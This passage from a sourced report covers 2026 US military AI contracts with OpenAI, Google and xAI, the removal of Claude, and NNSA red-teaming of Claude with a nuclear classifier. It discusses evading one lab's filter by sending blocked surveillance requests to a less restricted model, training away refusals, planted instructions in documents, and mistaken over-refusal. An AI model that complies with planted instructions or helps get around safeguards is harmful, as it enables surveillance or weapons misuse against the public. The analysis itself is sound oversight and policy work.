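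### The three limits and the clauses behind them

OpenAI explained the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes several clauses. The first lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," the wording Hegseth had demanded from Anthropic. The post also lists three "red lines," each broader than the clause meant to implement it.

| Limit as OpenAI states it | What the February clause prohibits |
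|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems | Taking over decisions that, under the same authorities, need a human's approval |
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with" existing surveillance law |

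The first clause does not stop OpenAI's models from directing a weapon if department policy lets that weapon choose its targets without a person's approval. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment. The blogger inrearkansas, in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, points out that the directive deals more with testing and compliance than with forbidding particular uses. A thoroughly tested autonomous weapon might therefore satisfy both the clause and the directive.

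### The March revision

The surveillance clause caused the most trouble because it left open the legal gap Amodei had warned about. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US agencies can legally buy Americans' personal information from data brokers and have AI analyze it, which may amount to mass surveillance.

Altman approached Michael about changing the contract, and on March 2 OpenAI added language to its post saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." A second sentence extends the prohibition to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the change but not formally signed it.

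The revision improved the contract. On a plain reading, it forbids a kind of surveillance that Jain says the law allows. If so, the department accepted a limit stricter than the law days after cutting off Anthropic for insisting on one. The government could reply that the clause only restates existing law, since it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", but then the sentence about purchased data would add very little.

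*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) finds a larger loophole in the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." Agencies that buy bulk data usually say they collect Americans' records incidentally, while looking for foreigners. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans and could still deny having tracked any of them deliberately.

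Laperruque, who also works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raises a second problem with the wording. The government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting information, not searching what it already holds. The new clause mentions the "use" of purchased data, which makes that argument harder to make here. But OpenAI has not indicated that the contract defines "tracking" or "monitoring," so it is unclear whether the military could, for example, use a model to profile everyone who visited certain websites.

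OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction because of those agencies' surveillance powers and heavy use of purchased data. But he asks what would stop an intelligence agency from having another military office run a query for it, or from getting access through a joint task force. The clauses OpenAI quoted do not contain the exclusion, so its exact terms are unknown.

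Jack Poulson, an independent journalist, reported that OpenAI already had a contract with US Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. HigherGov lists a one-year agreement from October 2025, worth up to $3.5 million, for "AI platform training." Cyber Command is a military command, so the contract does not directly contradict the department's assurance. But Cyber Command has long shared a commander and a headquarters site with the NSA, which makes Laperruque's question about borrowed access more pressing.

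### How far "lawful" limits use

If a contract permits only lawful purposes, an agency that used the models for something a court had clearly forbidden would breach the contract as well as the law. However, inrearkansas argues that a use that is only arguably illegal would not breach it, and that national-security law has too few court rulings to settle many questions, especially about a new technology.

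The government has also run very large surveillance programs while the laws OpenAI cites were in force. Laperruque notes that it collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government has never publicly explained how its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant. A lab that promises to follow the law may in practice be following a secret memo in which government lawyers interpret it.

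OpenAI answered that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. That is some evidence of the department's intentions, but the two sides could still disagree about what counts as "mass" surveillance.

In response to concerns that the government might change the rules, OpenAI said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today." This would be a valuable protection, particularly for weapons, because the department can rewrite its own directives without asking Congress. But the quoted clauses do not clearly provide it. Only the weapons directive is cited with the date of a particular version, and that sentence is about testing. The years attached to the surveillance statutes are part of their names, and "applicable law" would normally mean the law in force at any given time. The unpublished text may contain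 a clause that freezes the rules, but OpenAI could then have quoted it to answer its critics.

### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI expected to rely on technology for much of the enforcement that Anthropic had left to its contract. It deploys the models only through the cloud and says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack," meaning its technical safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that read a model's traffic and estimate whether it falls into a forbidden category. OpenAI says it can run and update them to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. Anthropic cannot do anything comparable with Claude Gov.

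A classifier is better at spotting some violations than others. A request to design a nerve agent looks dangerous, but the same request to match two lists of phone locations could be part of a search for a missing pilot or the surveillance of a protest. A reviewer would need to know where the data came from and why the user wanted it to tell which, and on a classified network that reviewer needs a security clearance.

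Presumably this is one reason OpenAI promised "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop," along with cleared engineers working beside government staff. The February 27 contract amendment, which The Intercept obtained, confirms that OpenAI will embed engineers to help government employees install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. Under that clause, their job is to make the system useful, but OpenAI also describes them as a safeguard. An engineer whose assignment depends on satisfying a commander may find it hard to be both.

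The same amendment has a section called "System Oversight." It might explain who reviews flagged requests and who may block them, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but that comparison means little because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Some of the safeguards were also unfinished when the deal was announced. In early March, Fortune reported that OpenAI "plans to build" the technical systems that would enforce the limits. OpenAI said it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready.

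OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. This argument is good for a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link, but weaker for a drone with a working connection or for data-center software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. Hegseth's planned AI agents for battle management could presumably run in a data center.

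A human reviewer may not add much protection either. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators reportedly spent less than a minute checking each target the software generated. One operator said he added only "a stamp of approval." A requirement for human control, whether in department policy or a lab's contract, is of little use if the reviewer approves everything.

### Whether OpenAI's contract protects more than Anthropic's

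OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments," including Anthropic's. It said other labs had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The evidence the court later accepted in Anthropic's lawsuit suggests that this was a fair description of Claude Gov.

Suppose an agency lawfully buys a city's phone-location records and uses a model to track thousands of residents. Anthropic's policy would forbid this, but Anthropic would probably never learn of it. Under its February terms, OpenAI might have noticed but would have had no clear ground to object. The March terms appear to forbid such tracking if it is deliberate, and OpenAI might also detect it. In this case, the revised contract could well protect Americans better than Anthropic's did, provided that the department signed the new language and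 the monitoring works.

Anthropic's contract had stronger limits on weapons. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, regardless of the department's policy, while OpenAI's published clause depends on that policy. The text OpenAI released therefore doesn't fully support its claim to better protection on both points.

Amodei was much harsher, calling the deal "80% safety theater" in a memo of about 1,600 words to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Fortune (2026) reported that he apparently wrote it within hours of the announcement, before the terms were revised in March. The memo's leak angered several people who had broadly sympathized with Anthropic, and Amodei apologized. Although he was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer, his charge was a largely fair description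 of the February clauses, which added little to existing law. It was premature about the monitoring, which nobody outside could yet assess.

The hardest question is what happens when OpenAI's safeguards block something lawful. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that both sides fought over the wording because they believed an "all legal use" clause would bar a lab from building safeguards that intentionally refuse legal and otherwise safe requests. If they were right, OpenAI's technology could enforce only the limits set by law or the contract. OpenAI says it has complete discretion, but Lewin's phrase "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms" suggests that the department has a say.

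If OpenAI is right, the department gave the company more power than it accused Anthropic of seeking, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, could stop the model from answering. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes that power risky to use, since a filter that blocks lawful requests would seem to fit the majority's broad reading of "manipulate." OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, but OpenAI's own design may leave it more exposed to such a designation than a purely contractual limit would.

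OpenAI repeated the three limits in a July 8 statement and said the role of AI companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A statute would be a better answer to the critics than another contract revision, because the public could read it and the department could not quietly renegotiate it.

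In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the deal and that the public was being asked to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth. OpenAI did not provide the specific contract language the outlet requested. Six months later, documents from The Intercept's lawsuit raised a new question about what OpenAI had agreed to.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

One of the documents was an updated version of OpenAI's prototype agreement, numbered P00003. Its deliverables included "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets." It defined mission models as OpenAI models that are designed for national-security uses and "have minimal refusal rates." It did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing or how to measure the refusal rate.

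A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. The dispute is over whether The Intercept received the same text that OpenAI agreed to.

The Intercept first asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon, who confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Defense Department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then suggested that the document might be a draft and blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing." He promised a full explanation but stopped responding. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

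OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Defense Department had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it, and that OpenAI "has never agreed" to such language. The department's spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would still be true if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on February 6 and a later version had replaced it.

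OpenAI's version is plausible, because successive drafts of an amendment can carry the same number and a separate signature page does not prove which draft the parties signed. But the lawyer's first confirmation counts against it, and so does The Intercept's request, which was only for final documents. The department could settle the matter by releasing the correct version, but it had not done so when The Intercept published its report in September.

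The February 27 contract has the same heading about "Mission Models," but the government redacted all the text under it. OpenAI apparently still had some obligation to test and refine special models, but outsiders cannot tell how the contract now defines them. Evans's own account shows that the department wanted "minimal refusal rates" in early 2026, within about a month of Hegseth's memorandum against usage restrictions.

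### Refusing too much and too little

A lab can reduce refusals whether or not a contract requires it. Engineers collect requests that the model wrongly declines, write the answers they want, and train the model to give similar ones. They can also have the model attempt each request several times and reward the helpful attempts. Anthropic made Claude Gov more willing to handle classified material while its usage restrictions were still in force. OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models still allows a model that has had safety training but refuses far less than ChatGPT does.

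Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards." That is one possible meaning. If a model refuses 80 of 1,000 test requests, 70 of them by mistake, removing the 70 mistakes would make it more useful without making it more dangerous. Removing all 80 refusals would lower the rate further, but it would also eliminate the 10 that protected someone. A contract that requires only a minimal refusal rate gives the lab no reason to keep those 10.

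The military has good reasons to want fewer mistaken refusals. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, it refused. That is sensible with an anonymous member of the public but would make the model useless to an officer planning a lawful operation. A refusal can also come at a bad moment, such as when a medic treating casualties asks how a nerve agent works. If this happens often, staff will learn to disguise their requests or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

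A model that almost never refuses creates risks for the military as well. A tired officer might paste in a target list that includes a hospital, or an enemy might plant instructions in a document that the model later reads. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a model trained to comply would remove one chance to catch such an order before someone carried it out. The effects of training can also spread beyond the intended subject, so engineers who teach a model to discuss airstrikes need to check that it has not become more willing to help with, say, poisoning a water supply.

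Khlaaf also objects to companies setting these limits because she regards that as the state's responsibility. Companies could respect that view by having the model flag an objection and let an accountable officer override it, with a record of who did so. The department would keep the final decision, and investigators could later see whether anyone had ignored a warning. The released text does not show whether OpenAI's models for classified networks work this way or how often they refuse.

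## Google, xAI and the replacement of Claude

xAI was the first lab to accept "all lawful use" on classified networks. It signed its agreement by February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Claude had been the only model on those networks, so Hegseth went into the meeting with an alternative under contract.

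Grok was a weak alternative to Claude. Axios reported that nobody knew whether it could fully replace Claude or how long that would take, and defense officials admitted that removing Claude would be very difficult. The department was also speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google. The New York Times described Google as close to a deal and OpenAI as "not close," though a defense official disputed the comparison. OpenAI signed four days later, and Google signed two months after that.

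### What xAI and Google agreed to

Neither xAI nor the department has published any limit on the military's use of Grok. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want." Altman was defending OpenAI's own deal at the time, so his remark is poor evidence of what xAI's contract contains.

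More is known about Google's agreement, which The Information reported on April 28. It allows "any lawful government purpose." Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full contract is classified and that an anonymous source inside the company described its limits. An official in Michael's office confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), and Google's spokesperson described the company's position similarly. The agreement's general terms are therefore fairly well established, but its exact wording is less certain.

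Google's Pentagon contract, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, names the same two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. The parties agree that the military "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and ..." But Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making."

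The mention of target selection improves on OpenAI's published clause, which does not name it. The rest is weaker than it looks, because contracts usually use "shall not" for a firm prohibition, and "should not" may only state what both sides prefer. The phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as someone supervised it.

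"Appropriate" leaves the most room for argument. The department's directive on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in a July letter how officials decide what is appropriate. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as denying that AI picks the targets. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, which is very little time to notice that a building is a school, though other people may review the plan afterward.

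If Google learned that an agency was using Gemini to track protesters through purchased location data, it could point to the surveillance clause. Officials could reply that the tracking was lawful, that an officer was supervising it, and that Google had signed away any veto. Whether Google could then sue depends on text that outsiders haven't seen. The missing veto matters less than critics suggest, because Anthropic had also offered to disavow any role in operational decisions. Google seems to have accepted a statement of intent instead of the firm prohibition Anthropic wanted.

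Google also has to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. Officials could use Google's clause to loosen a filter that blocks legitimate questions, or to turn off one that would have caught surveillance. Some of this may be routine, since Google also lets commercial developers adjust some of Gemini's content filters, and it described the deal as access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms." The published reports don't establish whether Google can refuse a request, or whether its duty extends to retraining the model.

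Google signed over the objections of about 600 employees, but it still turns down some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The company evidently decides which projects to enter, even if it has less say over what happens after it delivers a model.

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained fill few of the gaps. Those from xAI and Google have no oversight section, but they also don't include the companies' classified agreements, where such a section would most likely be. The government had not produced those agreements by September.

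### The announcement of May 1

On May 1 the department announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group of companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports name only seven companies because the department added Oracle in the afternoon, after the morning press release (Breaking Defense, 2026).

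In its statement, the department describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use." The New York Times reported that, according to the department, the companies had accepted "any lawful use." The systems would run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and at the higher Impact Level 7.

The eight signatories are a mixed group, so their number overstates the agreement among AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here mainly as cloud companies, and the Times judged their deals less significant than the earlier ones with xAI, OpenAI and Google. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model by the time of Warren's July letter, so it gave up little by accepting any lawful use of its models.

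| Company | Limits on use, as published or reported | Who controls the technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | None known | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, mostly tied to existing law and policy | OpenAI says it does |
| Google | Surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" go ahead without appropriate human oversight | Google must help change them on request |
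| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | None known | Unknown |

Warren complained that the department had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether the department had offered any of these companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The question is reasonable because both OpenAI and Google reportedly ended up with clauses about surveillance and weapons. Lewin, the State Department official, had said in February that Anthropic rejected the same compromise OpenAI accepted. If he was right, the department may have been consistent about its terms, and Anthropic wanted stronger ones.

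### Moving Claude off classified networks

The department's March 5 order gave its offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On March 17 the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

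Ordinary bureaucracy caused part of the delay. Scientific American reported that staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified network. An expert it interviewed said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." Users also had to change their habits, since each model makes different mistakes. An analyst who knows that one model tends to omit dates from long summaries will check for that, but may miss the errors its successor makes.

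Commanders had come to depend on Claude during the war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using the model, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic never told the military to stop, but if the report is accurate, officials were still prepared to compel the company after the break.

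By March 20 the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Generals and combatant commanders began calling small defense AI startups, according to Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). In early June, more than three months after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

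On September 10, just past the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved (reported by Vincent, among others). He said Maven and the rest of Palantir's systems had switched "months ago" and the remainder would follow by the end of the month. He did not explain what the percentage measured. It could refer to users, prompts or separate systems, which could represent very different amounts of work, and the last tenth may include the hardest cases.

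Sankar said on CBS on October 11 that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact. That is the clearest public statement that the move was finished, but he speaks for Palantir, whose systems had moved long before, according to Michael. His remark is therefore good evidence about Maven but weaker evidence about everything else. He also had a commercial reason to describe the change as painless, because he was advertising how easily Palantir's customers can switch models.

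Two weeks later, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) doubted that the military had stopped relying on Anthropic. But its evidence that Claude was difficult to remove comes from March news reports, which can't establish whether the removal was complete by October. The department most likely finished, or very nearly finished, in late September or early October, about a month late. No independent auditor has confirmed this.

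Toh and Mullins have a better case when they question whether the replacement is adequate. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them." But he had a strong interest in the switch succeeding, and he gave no test results. The comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because the department had little reason to approve new versions from a company it was removing. If it approved none, users were comparing a recent ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

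### GenAI.mil in practice

Most of the department's staff access these models through GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop described the rollout as hasty, according to Fortune. The talks with Anthropic were originally about this platform, but it never offered Claude.

Adding more models took longer than planned. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for the platform in February. In June the launch was due in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. ChatGPT launched on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Grok was added the same day under the name of Starshield AI, a SpaceX business. Hegseth had asked in a January memorandum for new models within 30 days of their public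 release, so the department's own checks were still delaying them.

Both additions are military versions that are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information, as Gemini already was. MeriTalk reported that 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million staff had used the platform by then, up from 1.3 million in the May announcement. These totals count everyone who has ever used it, so they are weak evidence of how useful people find it. Warren objected that the department had offered only such usage figures as evidence of success.

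Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent had different experiences with GenAI.mil. One uses it for "anything I can" and refuses to see any work that the team has not run through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home and said 20 minutes with it produces as much as four hours on government systems. This official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or build agents with it.

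The complaint about agents conflicts with the department's statement that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Perhaps permissions differ between offices, or the department counts a saved set of instructions as an agent while the official meant a program that carries out tasks by itself. The official's comparison with using Claude at home is mostly about access to other software, so it doesn't show that Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok is a worse model.

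### Bargaining with several suppliers

Michael now calls the reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic." He argued that the lead in AI changes every month and that the military would have been stuck if its only supplier had fallen behind. This is sound purchasing advice that any large company might follow, so having several suppliers is not in itself evidence of partial nationalization.

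Access to several labs' models weakens each lab's usage restrictions. According to Sankar, people who build AI applications on Palantir's software choose which model to use. Suppose OpenAI's monitoring blocks a request to match protesters' phones against a list of addresses. If the department considers the request lawful, and Grok is also available without an equivalent filter, an officer can send the request to Grok instead. OpenAI's restriction would keep OpenAI out of the surveillance but wouldn't prevent it. For uses like this, the supplier with the fewest restrictions sets the limit for the whole department, unless law or policy sets a stricter one.

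Open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run and modify, add to the pressure. Sankar said the department uses one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron. The government's own staff or a contractor could train away Nemotron's refusals without Nvidia's approval.

Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them," as Tillipman quotes him. Officials' treatment of Anthropic gives this some support. In April, after Amodei met senior officials at the White House, Trump said a deal for military use of Claude was still "possible." But if Michael is right about how fast the lead changes, having the best models might protect a lab for only a few months.

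The order in which the labs signed fits the idea that the department's bargaining position improved. OpenAI negotiated when the department was about to lose its only established classified model, and says it kept full control of its safeguards and then won a stronger surveillance clause. Google signed two months later and has to help change its filters on request. However, these are only two contracts, and Google may have cared less about controlling its safeguards. Warren quotes a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court in November.

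Still, replacing one lab's model took about seven months, even though the defense secretary demanded it and three major competitors wanted the work. If a lab is deeply embedded in military systems, its refusal can therefore disrupt the government's work, at least for a while. The next replacement should be quicker because the alternatives are already approved and installed.

The department has also replaced some of its dependence on Anthropic with dependence on the companies that connect the models to its systems. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. Officials could swap Claude for ChatGPT within Maven, but replacing Maven would be much harder. Toh and Mullins contrast this with the Second World War, when government planners set prices and allocated scarce materials, and argue that the state has been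 handing such power to private companies for decades. In their account, the government has gained bargaining power over individual labs but still relies on a wider system it doesn't own.

Civilian agencies may adopt the same terms. Tillipman reported in March that the General Services Administration had drafted a contract clause requiring AI suppliers to allow their systems to be used for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also bar those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own "discretionary policies." If the agency adopts the clause, a lab that wants to keep its own restrictions could no longer give up military work and rely on civilian agencies instead.

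## Joint safety work: nuclear screening, Mythos and the White House commitments

The government's contracts with the labs mostly settle what officials may do with a model. Officials and labs have also worked together to keep models from doing harm or helping other people do it. This work is the best argument for a close relationship between the government and the labs, because in some of it the government supplied something a private company could not get elsewhere.

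### Testing Claude for nuclear-weapons knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 its experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it misbehave) to find out whether it could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

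A lab can't check its model's answers about nuclear weapons design by hiring experts, as it can with medical advice. Under US law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Most people who know enough to judge the answers work in the government's weapons program and aren't allowed to discuss such information with outsiders. If Claude gave a user the dimensions of a weapon component, an Anthropic engineer couldn't tell whether the numbers were correct, a familiar mistake from public sources or a guess, but an NNSA physicist might recognize which at once.

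After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier to separate concerning conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic described the method in August 2025. NNSA first listed risk indicators that distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team, which turned the list into a real-time classifier.

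Testing the classifier was also difficult because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

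Anthropic thus learned what to look for without learning how to build a weapon. But NNSA had to leave out any indicator that would itself reveal a secret, so the classifier is presumably weakest against the most expert users, who might ask a narrow technical question that matches none of the listed indicators.

### What the test scores mean

The test set contained more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

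The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 219 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 81 were harmless.

A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be 3% or more. Even a much lower rate would matter, because almost all real users' conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. For example, given 100,000 harmless conversations and 20 dangerous ones, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate that caught 19 of the dangerous conversations would also flag 1,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags would be mistakes.

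Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. Anthropic had taken the test to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which looks optimistic given the flagged news conversations. Combining the tools still seems sensible, because a false alarm does little harm if something else catches it before anyone acts.

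The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test in one respect, because nobody wrote those prompts to test the classifier. But professional testers using deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than a careful spy. Anthropic also did not say how many prompts the classifier caught.

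Outsiders cannot repeat the test without the indicators and prompts. Keeping these secret is reasonable, because a spy could use them to practice evading the classifier, but it means the public sees only the method and a few percentages. Anthropic's account also omits what NNSA's experts got out of Claude during the year of red-teaming, which would be the best measure of the danger.

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier labs, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA. Adoption is voluntary, but it would make a difference because a determined user whom Claude refused could otherwise try another lab's model.

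### What the stop-work orders halted

Within days of President Trump's February 2026 order to drop Anthropic, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used." It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders. In public, a spokesperson said more mildly that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology," according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

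The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the orders without naming the projects, so outsiders have to infer what stopped. The wording best fits everyday use of Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of NNSA's weapons labs. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that Claude was available throughout Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also used Claude, but another part of the Energy Department oversees it, so NNSA's pause probably had less effect there.

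Work on building the classifier had probably ended before the orders. In an announcement about the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to use AI in science, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department. But in August 2025, Anthropic was still working with NNSA to evaluate its models for nuclear risks. If NNSA was still paying for those evaluations in March 2026, its instruction would have paused them too.

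NNSA could not have switched off the classifier, because it runs on Anthropic's own service. The more likely loss was expert testing of Anthropic's newer models, along with any updates to the list of indicators. The classifier could keep running if the two stopped working together, but it would gradually become less suited to the questions people ask.

The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covered any steps agencies had taken in response to Trump's directive, and it took effect in early April after a seven-day delay. On April 6 the government certified that it was complying, saying it had withdrawn its guidance against Anthropic, restored access to the company's products and told contractors to reinstate its services, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (2026). The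 General Services Administration, for example, publicly withdrew its February announcement and offered Anthropic's models again.

In August Judge Lin ruled that the Energy Department's orders were unlawful. The agencies had argued that they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping," but she rejected this because they had openly acted on the president's instructions. Her final order set aside the steps agencies had taken to carry out his directive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

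NNSA therefore almost certainly lifted the stop-work orders by early April, about a month after issuing them. Its experts still may not have resumed testing Claude. The injunction allowed agencies to end work with Anthropic for ordinary, lawful reasons, and the law firm's summary of the government's report does not mention nuclear testing.

### Government access to Mythos

On April 7, 2026, a few days after the injunction took effect, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. Early government access could therefore improve safety by giving officials time to fix important systems before others had similar tools.

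Anthropic said in a sworn statement that it briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and that it later gave government partners access. It said it also put "substantial resources" into securing critical software, at no cost to its national-security customers. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model.

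Two days later Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while leaders of its parent, the Defense Department, were still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to other news reports from about that time, NASA was also deploying the model, although it had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The White House budget office was reportedly setting up rules that would let agencies use the model.

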